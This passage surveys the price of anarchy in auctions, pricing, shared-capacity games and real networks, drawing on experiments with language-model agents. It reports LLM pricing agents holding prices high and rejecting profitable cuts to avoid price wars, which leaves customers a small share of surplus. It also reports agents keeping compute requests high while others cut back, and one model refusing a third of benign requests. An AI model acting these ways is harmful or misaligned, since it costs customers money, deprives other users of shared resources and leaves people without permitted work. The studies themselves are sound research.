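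The proposed remedy is a reverse second-price auction. Each provider bids a quality and a price to serve the user, and the platform picks the bid whose quality, valued in money, exceeds its price by the most. The user pays the winner an amount that leaves the user as well off as the second-best bid would have. A provider's own price therefore affects whether it wins but not what it receives. The winner's profit is the value of its answer, minus its cost, minus the user's gain from the second-best bid. Since a provider can't influence that gain, it does best by choosing the compute level that maximises value minus cost. At equilibrium the price of anarchy is 1.

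In the two-provider example, each provider would use its low mode and bid its cost. Provider 1 would win because its offer would be worth $1.40 − $0.25 = $1.15 to the user, while provider 2's would be worth 50 cents. The user would pay 90 cents and gain 50 cents, and provider 1 would make a profit of 65 cents. Welfare would be at its maximum, but the user would gain 5 cents less than under the wasteful arrangement. An efficient auction can therefore leave users worse off when one provider is far ahead of the rest.

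In the simulations with the nine models, the auction cut the number of answers generated per question from 16 to 2. It raised users' gain by 29% and welfare by 25%, while providers' profit fell by 28%. With the three reasoning models, users gained 2.8%, profit tripled and welfare rose by 4%. Both welfare increases were larger than those from correcting the compute levels alone, because the auction also sends each task to the provider that adds the most value. These results depend on the money value the researchers assigned to accuracy, and the auction works only if the platform can check that providers deliver the quality they promise. This is feasible for tasks such as coding, where tests can check the answers, but harder for open-ended requests.

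### Bidders with targets and budgets

Software already bids for advertisers in online ad auctions. As *Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting* (2022) explains, an advertiser gives an automated bidder a goal and some limits, and the bidder turns these into a bid for every auction. A typical instruction is to get as many sales as possible while keeping the average cost per sale below a target.

A bidder like this doesn't maximise profit, so the earlier guarantees don't cover it. Because only its average cost matters, it can overpay for one item if it got another cheaply. Suppose two advertising slots are sold in separate second-price auctions to agents that each want as much value as possible without spending more than the value they receive. Agent A values the first slot at $1, and nobody else wants it. Agent B values the second slot at $1 and bids $1 for it, while A values that slot at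 only 1 cent. A gets the first slot for free, so it can afford to bid $10 for the second and win it for $1. It has then spent $1.00 and received $1.01 in value. B can't win the slot back, because it would have to pay $10. The total value is $1.01, but it would have been $2 if B had won the second slot.

Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta proved in 2019 that if every advertiser bids optimally under such constraints, welfare is at least half the maximum in VCG auctions, which extend second-price auctions to several items. *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) gives the same tight bound for liquid (budget-capped) welfare when advertisers have both budgets and return targets. The 2023 bound assumes a "pacing" equilibrium, where each bidder sets all its bids by multiplying its values by a single factor. For agents with budgets but no return targets, a standard bidding algorithm achieves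 high liquid welfare even if the bids never settle.

A platform can guarantee more than half of the maximum welfare if it has a good estimate of what each slot is worth to each advertiser. *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World* (2021) proposes adding a boost to each bid before the bids are compared. With a boost of c times the bidder's value, welfare is at least (c + 1)/(c + 2) of the maximum when bidders have return targets but no budgets. This is 2/3 for c = 1 and 90% for c = 8. In the example above, a boost with c = 1 would raise the price of the second slot for agent A from $1 to $1.99, which it could not afford. The result doesn't require an equilibrium, only that bidders stay within their limits and avoid bids that are never better than some alternative. Its weakness is that the platform needs to know the values already, which an auction is largely meant to discover.

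### Misleading one's own agent

All these bounds take the agent's goal as given, but the user chooses that goal. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) describes this choice as part of a "meta-game" in which users first tell their learning agents what they want, perhaps untruthfully, and the agents then play against one another.

The Cournot game from the previous section, in which the price equals the total quantity, shows why a user might lie to its own agent. When two buyers each value a unit at 15, each buys 5 units at the Nash equilibrium and gets a payoff of 25. Suppose one user tells its agent that a unit is worth 18.75. If the agents settle at the equilibrium for the values they were given, the misinformed agent buys 7.5 units and the other buys 3.75. The price is 11.25, so the user who lied gets (15 − 11.25) · 7.5 = 28.1. The lie pays off because it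 commits the user's agent to buying more, which leads the other agent to buy less.

The other user can do the same. When each user picks the best lie in response to the other's, both claim a value of 18. Each agent buys 6 units at a price of 12, and each user gets a payoff of 18 instead of 25. Social welfare, including the seller, rises from 100 to 108, because the agents had been buying too little. An operator who assumed that agents pursue their users' true interests would predict both the payoffs and the welfare incorrectly.

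Kolumbus and Nisan found that when regret-minimising agents bid in repeated second-price auctions, users have an incentive to misstate their values to their agents, even though the format is designed to make truthful bidding optimal. In first-price auctions, users prefer to give their agents the true value and let them shade their bids below it. This supports using first-price auctions for AI agents, although the result concerns learning algorithms and may not extend to language models that reason about their instructions.

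An auction between misinformed agents may meet a guarantee of 63% of the maximum welfare according to the values they were given, but achieve far less according to their users' real values. An operator could not detect this by measuring the agents' regret, because it would have to calculate regret from the same false values.

### Agents that set prices

When several sellers offer the same product and customers all buy from the cheapest, selling works like a reverse auction in which the lowest price wins the market and the winner receives the price it named. In a single round, each seller gains by slightly undercutting the others until the price is close to cost, which economists call Bertrand competition. Sellers that meet repeatedly may instead hold back from undercutting today to avoid a price war tomorrow.

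Calvano and co-authors showed in 2020 that Q-learning agents selling slightly different products could learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Later work found that the effect depended heavily on the algorithm's settings. Fish and co-authors reported in 2024 that pricing agents based on language models also kept prices high.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents in a harsher setting, where sellers offer identical products. Each unit costs 10 cents to supply. Customers buy 1,000 units per period from the cheapest seller if its price is at most 36 cents, and sellers tied for the lowest price share the sales. With two sellers, competitive prices range from 10 to 12.6 cents.

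Most standard learning algorithms ended up in that range, though often slowly. Of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, 20 reached competitive prices within ten million periods. Two copies of UCB, which favours options that might still turn out well, kept prices near the ceiling. Low regret alone doesn't rule out high prices, because this game has coarse correlated equilibria in which both sellers charge more than the competitive price. A stricter standard, no *swap* regret, does rule out such prices, and two agents that meet it must end up with almost no profit. An agent meets this standard if it could not have gained by replacing one of its prices with another every time it used that price.

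Prices depended heavily on how the language-model agents, mostly copies of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, were deployed. One kind set a price in every period after reading a record of the last 100 periods, including its rival's prices. When two of these agents competed, prices stayed high, and customers kept only 15% of the total surplus. Another kind saw only summaries of its own results and, every 25 or 50 periods, chose the probability of charging each price. Two of these agents moved towards competitive prices, and customers kept 95% of the surplus.

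The efficiency ratio is 1 in both cases because customers buy the same 1,000 units at any price up to 36 cents. High prices only transfer money to the sellers, just as low bids transferred money from the seller in proportional sharing. In a second market, products differed and high prices drove some customers away. Two agents with full price records lost 12.9% of the welfare at the Nash equilibrium there, while agents that saw only summaries and updated every 50 periods lost 0.8%. An operator who checked only total welfare would miss most of the harm in the first market and some of it in the second.

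The high prices are not an equilibrium of a single round. At 36 cents, two sellers each make $130 per period, but either one could make $247 by cutting its price by a single step of 1.3 cents. Each therefore has a regret of $117 per period, so neither the equilibrium bounds nor the no-regret bounds apply. The agents' written notes suggest why they didn't undercut each other. In them, the agents often mentioned avoiding price wars and sometimes rejected a profitable price cut because the rival might respond. Such notes may not reflect how a model actually decides, but these are consistent with the prices the agents set.

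The information available to an agent affected prices more than the format of its answer. In the market with differing products, prices stayed at the monopoly level when agents were asked for probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history roughly halved the gap between prices and the competitive level. The agents that updated every 50 periods had the same profit-focused prompt as those that kept prices high, so a regulator could not have told them apart by reading their prompts. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, but they consider the effect on customers a serious concern.

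Sellers may have good reason to adopt these agents even if prices don't rise at first. Over 2,000 periods, an agent that saw only summaries and updated every 25 periods took 71% to 72% of the profit against four standard learning algorithms. It did this mainly by undercutting them while they were still exploring. The advantage disappeared against some algorithms that used the rival's prices to calculate what every alternative would have earned. One of these took 71% of the profit against an agent with full price records.

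Hiding rivals' prices doesn't reliably keep prices down when different kinds of agents compete. In one run, an agent with full price records faced an agent that set probabilities every period and could also see the first's prices. The first agent held its price at 36 cents while the second matched it or priced one step lower, and they earned a combined 98% of the monopoly profit. When the second agent could not see the first's prices, the average price fell to 26 cents, still twice the competitive level, because the second agent could learn from its own sales that high prices were profitable.

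More sellers didn't always help either. Markets with three sellers of mixed kinds became competitive, but when four agents all had full price records, each charged 36 cents from period 74 onwards. Each of these mixed and larger markets was run only once, so we can't tell how often these outcomes occur.

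## What do language-model agents do when capacity is limited?

Auctions and prices allocate scarce capacity, but many shared resources have a hard limit and no price. Each agent has to decide whether to request a slot without knowing how many others will, and too many requests overload the resource, so some or all of them fail.

### The El Farol problem

Ilami and Heydari's bar game, in which going is worthwhile only if the bar isn't too full, is a version of the El Farol problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur described in 1994 and which is named after a bar in Santa Fe. Any forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong. For example, if everyone expects a quiet evening, everyone goes and the bar is packed.

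Choosing at random avoids this trap. If N agents share a resource with room for C of them, and each independently requests it with probability C/N, average demand equals capacity. With four agents and two slots, each agent requests a slot with probability 1/2, which gives 16 equally likely outcomes. Four of these outcomes have exactly three requests and one has four, so the resource is overloaded in 5/16 of rounds, or 31.25%.

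*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) uses this rule as its benchmark for language models, but selfish agents would not follow it. In the paper's game, an agent scores +1 if it requests a slot when there is room or holds back during an overload, and −1 otherwise. If the other three agents decide by coin toss, requesting scores +1 half the time and holding back only one time in eight, so an agent does better by always requesting.

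If all four agents use the same probability, the only equilibrium is for each to request a slot about 65% of the time, which overloads the resource in 57% of rounds. In another equilibrium, three agents always request a slot and the fourth never does, so every round is overloaded. None of the three gains by holding back alone, because there would then be room and holding back would score −1.

### Groups of three and four

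Mori and Johnson ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents and one or two slots. The agents knew how many agents and slots there were and saw the total demand in the last five to ten rounds. With four agents and two slots, larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller ones (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%. The predicted equilibrium rate is 57%, so the smaller models came close to it and the larger ones did clearly worse.

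The evidence is too weak to conclude that more capable models are worse at sharing. Mori and Johnson warn that their runs also differed in other ways, including the personality the prompt gave each agent and the method of adding randomness to its choices. They give no confidence intervals for the comparison. The groups were tiny, and even the newest model dates from 2025.

The personality set in the prompt could alone account for a gap of this size. In groups of three larger models with one slot, the overload rate was 25% when every agent was prompted to be cautious, close to the random benchmark of 25.9%. It was 70% for contrarians, 81% for agents that expected recent patterns to continue, and 89% for optimists.

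Mori and Johnson suggest that the models overloaded the resource because they reasoned alike and so acted in sync. Their figures support this only in part. Overloading two slots takes at least three requests, so an overload rate of 72.5% requires an average of at least 2.175 requests per round. The larger models must therefore have requested more than the capacity on average, which synchronisation cannot explain.

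The results for groups with a single personality support the same conclusion. By the paper's own measure, the agents' requests in these groups were almost uncorrelated from round to round. The optimists seem simply to have requested slots too often. Three independent agents that each request a single slot 80% of the time will overload it in about 90% of rounds.

Agents also failed to settle on a moderate rate of requests. Mori and Johnson sorted all 154 agents into clusters by behaviour, and no cluster behaved like the random benchmark. Almost half the agents fell into a cluster that requested a slot in about 85% of rounds and rarely got one. Another quarter requested one in only 20% of rounds, and their longest spells without success averaged 73.5 rounds.

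### Overload is not welfare

The larger models' overload rate was 2.32 times the benchmark, but this figure is not a price of anarchy. A planner would never overload the resource, so using the planner's overload rate as the denominator would mean dividing by zero. The agents also may not have been at an equilibrium. Most importantly, an overload rate counts overloaded rounds without measuring how much value is lost in them.

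That loss depends on what happens to the excess requests. If each successful request is worth the same and nobody gets service during an overload, the larger models achieved at most 27.5% of the maximum welfare and the smaller ones at most 46.2%, compared with 50% for random requests.

If an overloaded resource still fills both slots and rejects only the excess, every overloaded round has the maximum welfare. The larger models then achieved at least 72.5% overall and might have beaten the random-request benchmark of 81%. The same data are therefore consistent with a severe loss or with hardly any. An operator needs to know how its resource handles excess requests before worrying about the overload rate.

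### Does learning help?

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson studied how agents' behavior depends on the ratio of capacity to agents. Seven agents shared one to six slots over 500 rounds. They ran language models with at most 410 million parameters, small enough to fit on a phone or a medical device. Each model read recent demand as a list of digits and predicted the next digit. Separate code turned this prediction into a probability of requesting a slot. In some versions, a simple learning rule also adjusted how far each agent followed or went against its model's forecast.

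When there were fewer than about half as many slots as agents, random requests at the benchmark rate caused the fewest overloads, and identical agents with the learning rule caused the most. When the ratio of slots to agents was above about 0.6, agents with different models and the learning rule almost eliminated overload. The ranking also changed near a ratio of one half in groups of 11 and 15 agents.

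Johnson attributes the crossover to the size of the agents' factions. In a version where agents could also join others with similar tendencies, the seven agents usually split into two opposing factions of three, with one agent left over. A faction of three fits into four slots but overloads two. When slots were scarce, joining factions was still better than forming one large herd. In groups of 15, joining factions lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at a ratio of 0.40 and raised it by 8.9 points at 0.67.

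The good results with plentiful capacity look weaker when measured by welfare, because the factions avoided overload partly by leaving slots empty. On average, only three or four agents requested a slot, even when there were six. If agents requested slots at random at the benchmark rate of 6/7, they would overload six slots in 34% of rounds. An average of 3.6 agents per round would still get a slot if an overload served nobody, and 5.7 would if the resource rejected only the excess.

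Agents can also win this game by holding back when the resource is overloaded, so a high win rate can be misleading. With one slot, agents that followed their models' forecasts won 84.2% of the time, even though the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. Most of those wins must have come from holding back, since a slot was rarely available. In real systems, holding back from an overloaded server may save some effort, but it leaves the task undone.

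Johnson's agents are better evidence about the learning rule than about current language models. The agents only predict the next digit, so they can't read a description of the problem and reason about it as current models can.

### Sixteen agents and two servers

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari ran the fullest test with recent models in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, using responses collected in October 2026. Sixteen agents each had four rounds to finish one job. In each round, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. If a server received too many requests, it picked among them at random, and the rejected agents could try again in the next round.

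When both servers worked normally, telling agents how many requests each server had received in the previous round made them move together. In each of the 12 groups of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, all 16 agents first chose server A, which processed six jobs. The ten rejected agents then all switched to server B, which processed two, and the remaining eight all went back to A. Learning algorithms that react strongly to delays swing between servers in the same way.

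With the request counts, every job met its deadline, but jobs waited an average of 1.25 rounds before succeeding. Without the counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the average wait was 0.83 rounds. A planner could have filled both servers in the first two rounds, for an average wait of 0.5 rounds, so the total wait was 2.5 times the optimum with the counts and 1.67 times without them.

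The same counts helped agents when server A failed for two rounds and then recovered. The status report was two rounds old, so it still listed A as unavailable after the recovery, but the counts already included successful requests to A. With one version of the report, groups of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 20% of their deadlines when they saw the counts and 74% when they didn't. Hiding request counts to prevent synchronisation can therefore leave agents unaware of working capacity.

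Agents also needed a reason to test a server listed as down. Ezaki and colleagues tested 12 agents that had so far used only B, when A had just recovered. Without an explanation that A might come back, Luna and Haiku never tried it in 1,152 decisions. When given a 69-word description of how A could recover, both models tried it. With the more detailed of two report layouts, Haiku chose A 99% of the time and Luna 58%. Luna's groups completed an average of 7.5 out of eight possible jobs, while Haiku's completed 6.1 because they left B almost empty.

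### Good news for everyone at once

The clearest loss came in the last round, when nine jobs remained. A could process six and B two, but the status report still showed A as down. Every agent then received a correct record showing that A had processed a job in the previous round.

Most models sent all nine jobs to A. Six succeeded, three failed, and B was unused. The table shows completed jobs as a share of the eight that were possible, which is an efficiency ratio if every job has the same value. Each figure is an average over 24 groups. In the test shown in the last column, each agent also received its own random number between 0 and 1, with no instructions for using it.

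| Model | No success record | Shared success record | Shared record and private number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 79% | 76% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72% | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 27% | 75% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73% | 61% | 93% |

Sharing the record clearly helped only Sol. Almost all of Sol's agents had stayed with B until they saw the record. Gemini lost work in the opposite way, by sending about two thirds of its requests to the smaller server. For the other four models, the differences between the first two columns could be due to chance.

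No equilibrium explains these losses. When all nine agents use A, each has a 6/9 chance of success, but any one of them would be certain to succeed by switching to B. With seven agents at A and two at B, nobody gains by switching. An agent at A succeeds with probability 6/7 and would have only a 2/3 chance at B, while an agent at B always succeeds. Under this split, the agents complete eight jobs, the maximum possible. It is the only equilibrium in which no agent randomizes, so the price of anarchy for such equilibria is 1.

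Nine agents choosing at random could also have done better. If each picked A with probability 0.81, no agent would gain by changing its choice, and the group would complete 7.29 jobs on average. The best probability for independent choices, 0.74, gives an average of 7.40 jobs, or 93% of the maximum.

The agents did not know that only nine of them remained, so they couldn't have calculated these probabilities. Telling them how many remained made little difference to the outcome. Haiku still sent every request to A. Luna's share of requests to A rose from 71% to 92% with one report layout and fell from 100% to 80% with the other.

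The loss from crowding depends on the load. If only six jobs are left, A can process them all and nothing is lost. Nothing is lost either when nine jobs have two rounds instead of one, since the rejected agents can try again. The relative loss grows when A has room for only three jobs. Haiku then completed three of a possible five jobs (60%). In that setting, sharing the correct record reduced Luna's efficiency ratio from 94% to 75%, because more of its agents chose a server that could not take them.

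### Why copies choose alike

The random benchmark assumes that each agent chooses independently, with a probability suited to the capacity. Copies of one model can easily break these assumptions.

Mori and Johnson calculate what happens when choices are correlated. If each of N agents makes a request with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the variance of total demand is

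N·p(1 − p)·[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For four agents that toss separate coins, the variance in demand is 1. If they all follow the same coin, the correlation ρ is 1 and the variance is 4. Average demand is still two requests, but all four agents request a slot in half the rounds, so the overload rate rises from 31.25% to 50%. Larger groups are more sensitive to correlation. With 100 agents, a correlation of only 0.05 makes the variance about six times as large as it would be if they chose independently.

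Agents' choices can become correlated without the agents communicating or copying one another. In the final round with two servers, the nine agents received identical prompts and could not see one another's choices. To check whether their answers behaved like independent draws from one distribution, Ezaki and colleagues used the choices of 11 groups to predict how many jobs the twelfth would complete. In the conditions where choices varied, the average prediction error was only 0.056 jobs.

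The copies' choices are correlated because they share a prompt, which gives every copy the same probability of choosing A. Changing the prompt shifts that probability for all of them at once. When Sol's agents saw the success record, their probability of choosing A rose from 1% to 100%. A large group averages out the randomness in individual choices, but not an error in the probability they share. Perhaps for a similar reason, copies of GPT-4o crowded onto one of two equal routes when they saw their full chat history.

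Asking agents to think about the others may not break the pattern, because copies are likely to reach the same conclusion about one another. In earlier experiments, Ezaki and colleagues warned every agent that other drivers might follow the same advice. The agents all reacted in similar ways, and the congestion continued.

### Different numbers for different agents

A private random number works because it gives copies of one model different inputs. Sol's agents seem to have applied a rough threshold to their numbers without being told to. In one test, they never chose B when their number was below 0.7, and they chose B two thirds of the time when it was higher.

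The agents did better because their numbers differed, not just because they had numbers. Sol's groups of nine agents completed 7.25 jobs on average when the agents had different numbers, 6.00 when they had none, and 5.12 when they all had the same one. The same 24 numbers were used in the different-number and same-number conditions, and Sol's agents chose A about 74% of the time in both. But when a group shared a low number, all its agents chose A, and when it shared a high number, most chose B, which had room for only two. Gemini's agents completed 7.25 jobs with different numbers and 5.50 with a shared one.

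The remedy is easy to apply, but it doesn't work for every model. The numbers had no effect on Haiku and almost none on Luna. Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number, and these refusals lost more work than better spreading could have saved.

An explicit rule is more dependable if it covers every agent. The researchers told agents with numbers below 0.22 to use B and left the rest free to choose. This raised Haiku's average from 6.00 to 7.33 jobs but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because many of Luna's free agents also moved to B. (The same rule helped Luna in a later test in which agents knew that nine remained.) When the rule also told everyone else to use A, Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs.

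Even if every agent followed its instructions, the group would not always complete eight jobs, because the number of agents with low draws varies from group to group. Filling both servers every time would require someone to assign the places, or another round in which rejected agents could try again.

### Is a diverse group better?

These studies seem to disagree about whether diversity among agents helps. Ezaki and colleagues found that differences between agents increased the work they completed, while Johnson concluded that mixing models makes overload worse when capacity is scarce.

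Much of the conflict comes from what each study compares. In Johnson's low-overload baseline, each agent tosses its own coin, with the right probability for the capacity. These agents run the same program, but their choices are fully independent. Among the agents that learned, the group with identical models caused more overload under scarcity than the group with different models. The studies also differed in the ratio of capacity to agents. In the final round with two servers, nine agents shared eight places, and Johnson also found that diversity helped when capacity was that plentiful.

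Using models from different developers does not guarantee different choices. After seeing the success record, Luna, Haiku, Sol and Opus all sent practically every valid request to A, so a group mixing those four would have crowded A as badly as a group running only one of them. If a group instead had six agents from those four models and three Gemini agents, the six would fill A and most of the Gemini agents would go to B. At the choice rates in the experiment, this group would complete about 7.7 jobs, more than nine copies of any one model could average by choosing independently. The experiment did not test mixed groups, so this figure is only a calculation. It also depends on Gemini's preference for B, which happens to suit these capacities.

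### When asking for more pays

With two servers, an agent that chose the more crowded one hurt itself as well as the group. In other systems, each agent benefits from asking for too much, and private random numbers would not remove the problem.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* describes such a case. Five agents that generate images, text, video, code and speech share a server with 20 units of computing power. In each of five rounds, an agent requests between 2 and 8 units, and more computing power means better output. If the requests add up to more than 20, the server multiplies every agent's request by

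(20 / total requests)²

If all five agents request 4 units, each gets 4. If all request 8, the total is 40 and each gets a quarter of its request, or 2 units, so half of the server's capacity is lost.

An agent still gains by asking for more. If the other four request 4 units each, an agent that raises its own request from 4 to 8 receives 5.6 units, while each of the others' shares falls to 2.8 units. Requesting 8 gives an agent the most computing power whatever the others do. If the agents are purely selfish, the only equilibrium is therefore for everyone to request 8, which delivers 10 units in total instead of 20. Measured by computing power, the efficiency ratio is 50%. The loss in output quality could be larger or smaller, depending on how much each task benefits from extra power.

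The agents in the experiment were not purely selfish, because their prompts also asked them to avoid exceeding the limit. The experiment used three versions of the prompt: one put the agent's own quality first, one put staying within the limit first, and one gave both goals without ranking them. The last two reduced the loss, but none eliminated it, even though agents received a report on the allocations after every round. Some agents kept their requests high and left the others to cut back. Five rounds and three repetitions are too few to show whether agents would eventually have learned restraint.

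The same researchers treat another experiment as a failure, although the agents did well by one measure. Three agents each needed the same processor for a six-hour stage and then a four-hour stage, but only 20 hours were available at a price they could afford. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. When this move was free, the first and third agents tended to help each other, so both finished and the second did not.

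That was unfair to the second agent, but 20 hours are enough for only two complete jobs. If the agents had taken turns, all three would have finished the first stage after 18 hours, and none could have completed the second in the remaining two. When the researchers charged $80 for each use of the privilege, the alliance broke down sooner and only one agent finished.

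## How large is the loss in real networks and compute clusters?

The loss figures so far come from theorems, simulations and laboratory games. To measure the price of anarchy of a working system, a researcher needs a record of what the agents did, a latency function for every link or server, and the lowest total delay a planner could have achieved with the same traffic. An error in any of these can greatly change the result.

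### What can distort the ratio

In the first two-server example, everyone uses the fast server and waits one second, while a planner could cut the average to 3/4 of a second. Suppose a researcher calculates this equilibrium without observing the agents, but 20% of them stay on the slow server out of habit. The average wait is then 0.84 seconds, so the true ratio is 1.12 rather than the calculated 4/3.

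Latency functions are harder to check. If all the agents are on the fast server and wait one second, the data fit a delay of x and a delay of x⁴ equally well, but the ratio is 1.33 for x and 2.15 for x⁴. Finding the optimum requires knowing the delays at loads that may never have occurred, so records of a system at equilibrium may not include them.

Nobody observes the optimum, so researchers have to calculate it from estimates of demand and delay. If their search stops at a suboptimal assignment, the ratio comes out too low. If they replace the optimum with something easier to measure, such as the delay on an empty network, the ratio comes out too high. In this example, the fast server has no delay when empty, so the substitute would make the ratio infinite.

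### Roads

In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2007), Youn, Jeong and Gastner calculated the ratio for the main roads of three cities. For Boston, they used Google Maps to find the length and number of lanes of 246 road segments. They assumed a speed limit of 35 miles per hour and a standard type of formula for how delay rises with traffic. They computed the equilibrium and the optimum for cars driving from Harvard Square to Boston Common.

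In Boston, the ratio of actual to optimal delay peaked at 1.30, with 10,000 cars per hour. The peaks for one trip across London and one across New York were 1.24 and 1.28. At the Boston peak, drivers waste 23% of their travel time, not the 30% that Youn and colleagues report, because the excess is 30% of the optimal time rather than of the time drivers actually spend. Youn and colleagues also found that closing any one of six road segments in Boston, seven in London or twelve in New York would shorten the average journey, which is an effect known as Braess's paradox.

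The researchers did not observe any drivers, and in each city all the cars made the same trip with no other traffic on the roads. The results also depend on a delay formula whose congestion term grows with the tenth power of traffic. Under this formula, driving a road at 50% above capacity takes 12.5 times as long as when it is empty, compared with 1.8 times under a more common version that uses the fourth power. Even so, the ratios are far below the theoretical maximum for tenth-power delays, which is about 3.5.

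These figures are also peak values. According to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019), the ratio in all three cities is 1 in light traffic, fluctuates at intermediate levels, and returns to 1 in heavy traffic.

Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, estimated demand and drivers' costs from recorded traffic in Eastern Massachusetts. They found an average price of anarchy of about 1.5, according to Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *Routing Games in the Wild*. They used inverse optimisation, which means finding cost functions that would make the observed traffic an equilibrium. This method assumes that drivers had reached an equilibrium, so it can't test whether they had.

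Monnot and colleagues instead studied individual commuters: 15,875 students in Singapore who carried sensors that logged their location every 13 seconds for up to four days. Among students who used the same kind of transport every morning, about 94% also took the same route, so their behaviour had largely settled.

Students had not settled on the fastest routes. The researchers compared each student with the fastest one who left the same neighbourhood at about the same time, for the same school, by the same kind of transport. Among the other students, the median gap was 4 minutes 40 seconds and the mean was about 6 minutes, on trips that averaged 29 minutes. About 5% of students lost more than 22 minutes.

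This "imitation regret" differs slightly from the regret in the no-regret theorems. It compares a student with the best choice on that day, which is a harder standard than the best fixed choice over many days, but it ignores routes that nobody in the group took. Some of the gap may also be due to luck. The same student was always fastest in 113 of the 230 groups that stayed the same for at least two days, but in a group of two, chance alone would produce that result over two days half the time.

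Monnot and colleagues bounded the price of anarchy without using latency functions. They divided the recorded travel time by the time the same trips would take without congestion, which they obtained from Google's route planner. No central planner could beat the congestion-free time with the same modes of transport, so the price of anarchy is at most 1.34. They contrast this with the theoretical maximum of 2.151 for fourth-power delays, which would mean about 730,000 more hours of travel a day in Singapore. The two figures are compatible because the theoretical one is only an upper limit.

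The figure of 1.34 also combines two very different bounds, 1.18 for bus and train users and 1.86 for car users. It is closer to the public transport bound because public transport accounts for about three quarters of the uncongested travel time. The study therefore does not rule out a loss well above 4/3 for drivers, whose route choices congest the roads. An earlier version, *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017), put the overall figure at 1.11 to 1.22, so even this simple measure is sensitive to how researchers process the data.

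In the journal version, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2022) rename the measure the Free-flow Index. The new name is better because the index measures all congestion, not just the part caused by selfishness.

Real drivers may also avoid the worst cases because they never consider very slow routes. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (Benita, Bilò and colleagues, 2020) models commuters who consider only routes whose uncongested time is within some factor of the fastest route's. The two-server example breaks this condition for any factor, since the fast server takes no time when empty. Suppose instead that one route takes 1 + x minutes when a fraction x of drivers use it and the other always takes 2. Half of the delay at equilibrium is fixed, so the ratio is only 8/7, the lower bound given earlier for such links.

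### Selfish routing on the Internet

Selfish routing adds little delay on networks resembling the Internet, as Qiu, Yang and colleagues found in *On Selfish Routing in Internet-Like Environments* (2003). They simulated the backbone of a large Internet provider, using its actual link capacities and estimates of its traffic for three hours in November 2002. They also used maps of nine other providers' networks and some randomly generated networks. When every user chose its own routes, the average delay was usually almost the same as under optimal routing and always within 30% of it. It was also lower than under the providers' default routing, by more than half on some networks.

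Qiu and colleagues suggest that traffic on real networks is spread widely enough that only a few links become congested. But even at the lightest load they tested on the provider's backbone, selfish routing almost completely filled the busiest link, which default routing left mostly idle. Optimal routing filled it to about 90%, because it also favours the shortest paths. Many operators keep their backbone links well below half full so that they can redirect traffic when a link or router fails. Measured by average delay, the price of anarchy here is close to 1, but selfish routing still uses up the spare capacity the operator was relying on.

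Selfish users can also undermine the operator's attempts to fix this. When the operator changes its routes to relieve a busy link, users respond by changing theirs, so the traffic no longer matches what the operator planned for.

### Choosing how fast to send

Senders also compete through their congestion-control algorithms, which determine how fast each one transmits. The two most common are CUBIC and BBR. CUBIC sends more and more data until a packet gets lost, then cuts the amount in transit by 30%. BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, estimates the available bandwidth and the shortest round-trip time, and its first version mostly ignores lost packets. *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that BBR carries about 40% of Internet traffic by volume.

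Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022), in *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?*, treat websites' choice of congestion control algorithm as a game in which everyone wants the highest speed. When only a few senders on a link use BBR, each gets more than an equal share of the bandwidth. This advantage shrinks as others switch to BBR, and it can become a disadvantage before everyone has switched. The equilibrium is then a mix of BBR and CUBIC in which no sender gains by changing algorithm. Mishra and colleagues found such mixes in tests with 50 senders on one link. CUBIC was more common at equilibrium when the link had a larger buffer for waiting packets.

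The link stays full whether senders use CUBIC or BBR, so the choice of algorithm mainly affects how they divide the capacity and how long their packets queue. In a test with ten senders, the queueing delay barely fell until all ten used BBR. At a mixed equilibrium, each sender gets roughly an equal share of the link, as it would if everyone used BBR, but its packets queue for longer. All the senders would be better off if they all used BBR, but then one could gain speed by switching back to CUBIC. Mishra and colleagues don't calculate a price of anarchy, which would depend on how much senders care about delay.

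The paper's result assumes long transfers that have reached a steady state. In a mailing-list thread that Taht (2022) started about the paper, Neal Cardwell, one of BBR's developers, pointed to this assumption and noted that much traffic, such as web pages, consists of short transfers.

Even long transfers may not settle. *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* (Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid, 2025) shows that the two algorithms often make each other oscillate. About every ten seconds, BBR almost stops sending so that the queue can empty and it can measure the shortest round-trip time. CUBIC keeps sending, and if it has a lot of data in transit, the queue doesn't empty and BBR's estimate is too high (by 34% in one test). BBR then keeps more data in transit for the next ten seconds, which causes packet losses and makes CUBIC back off. At the next measurement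 the queue does empty, BBR's estimate falls, and CUBIC recovers.

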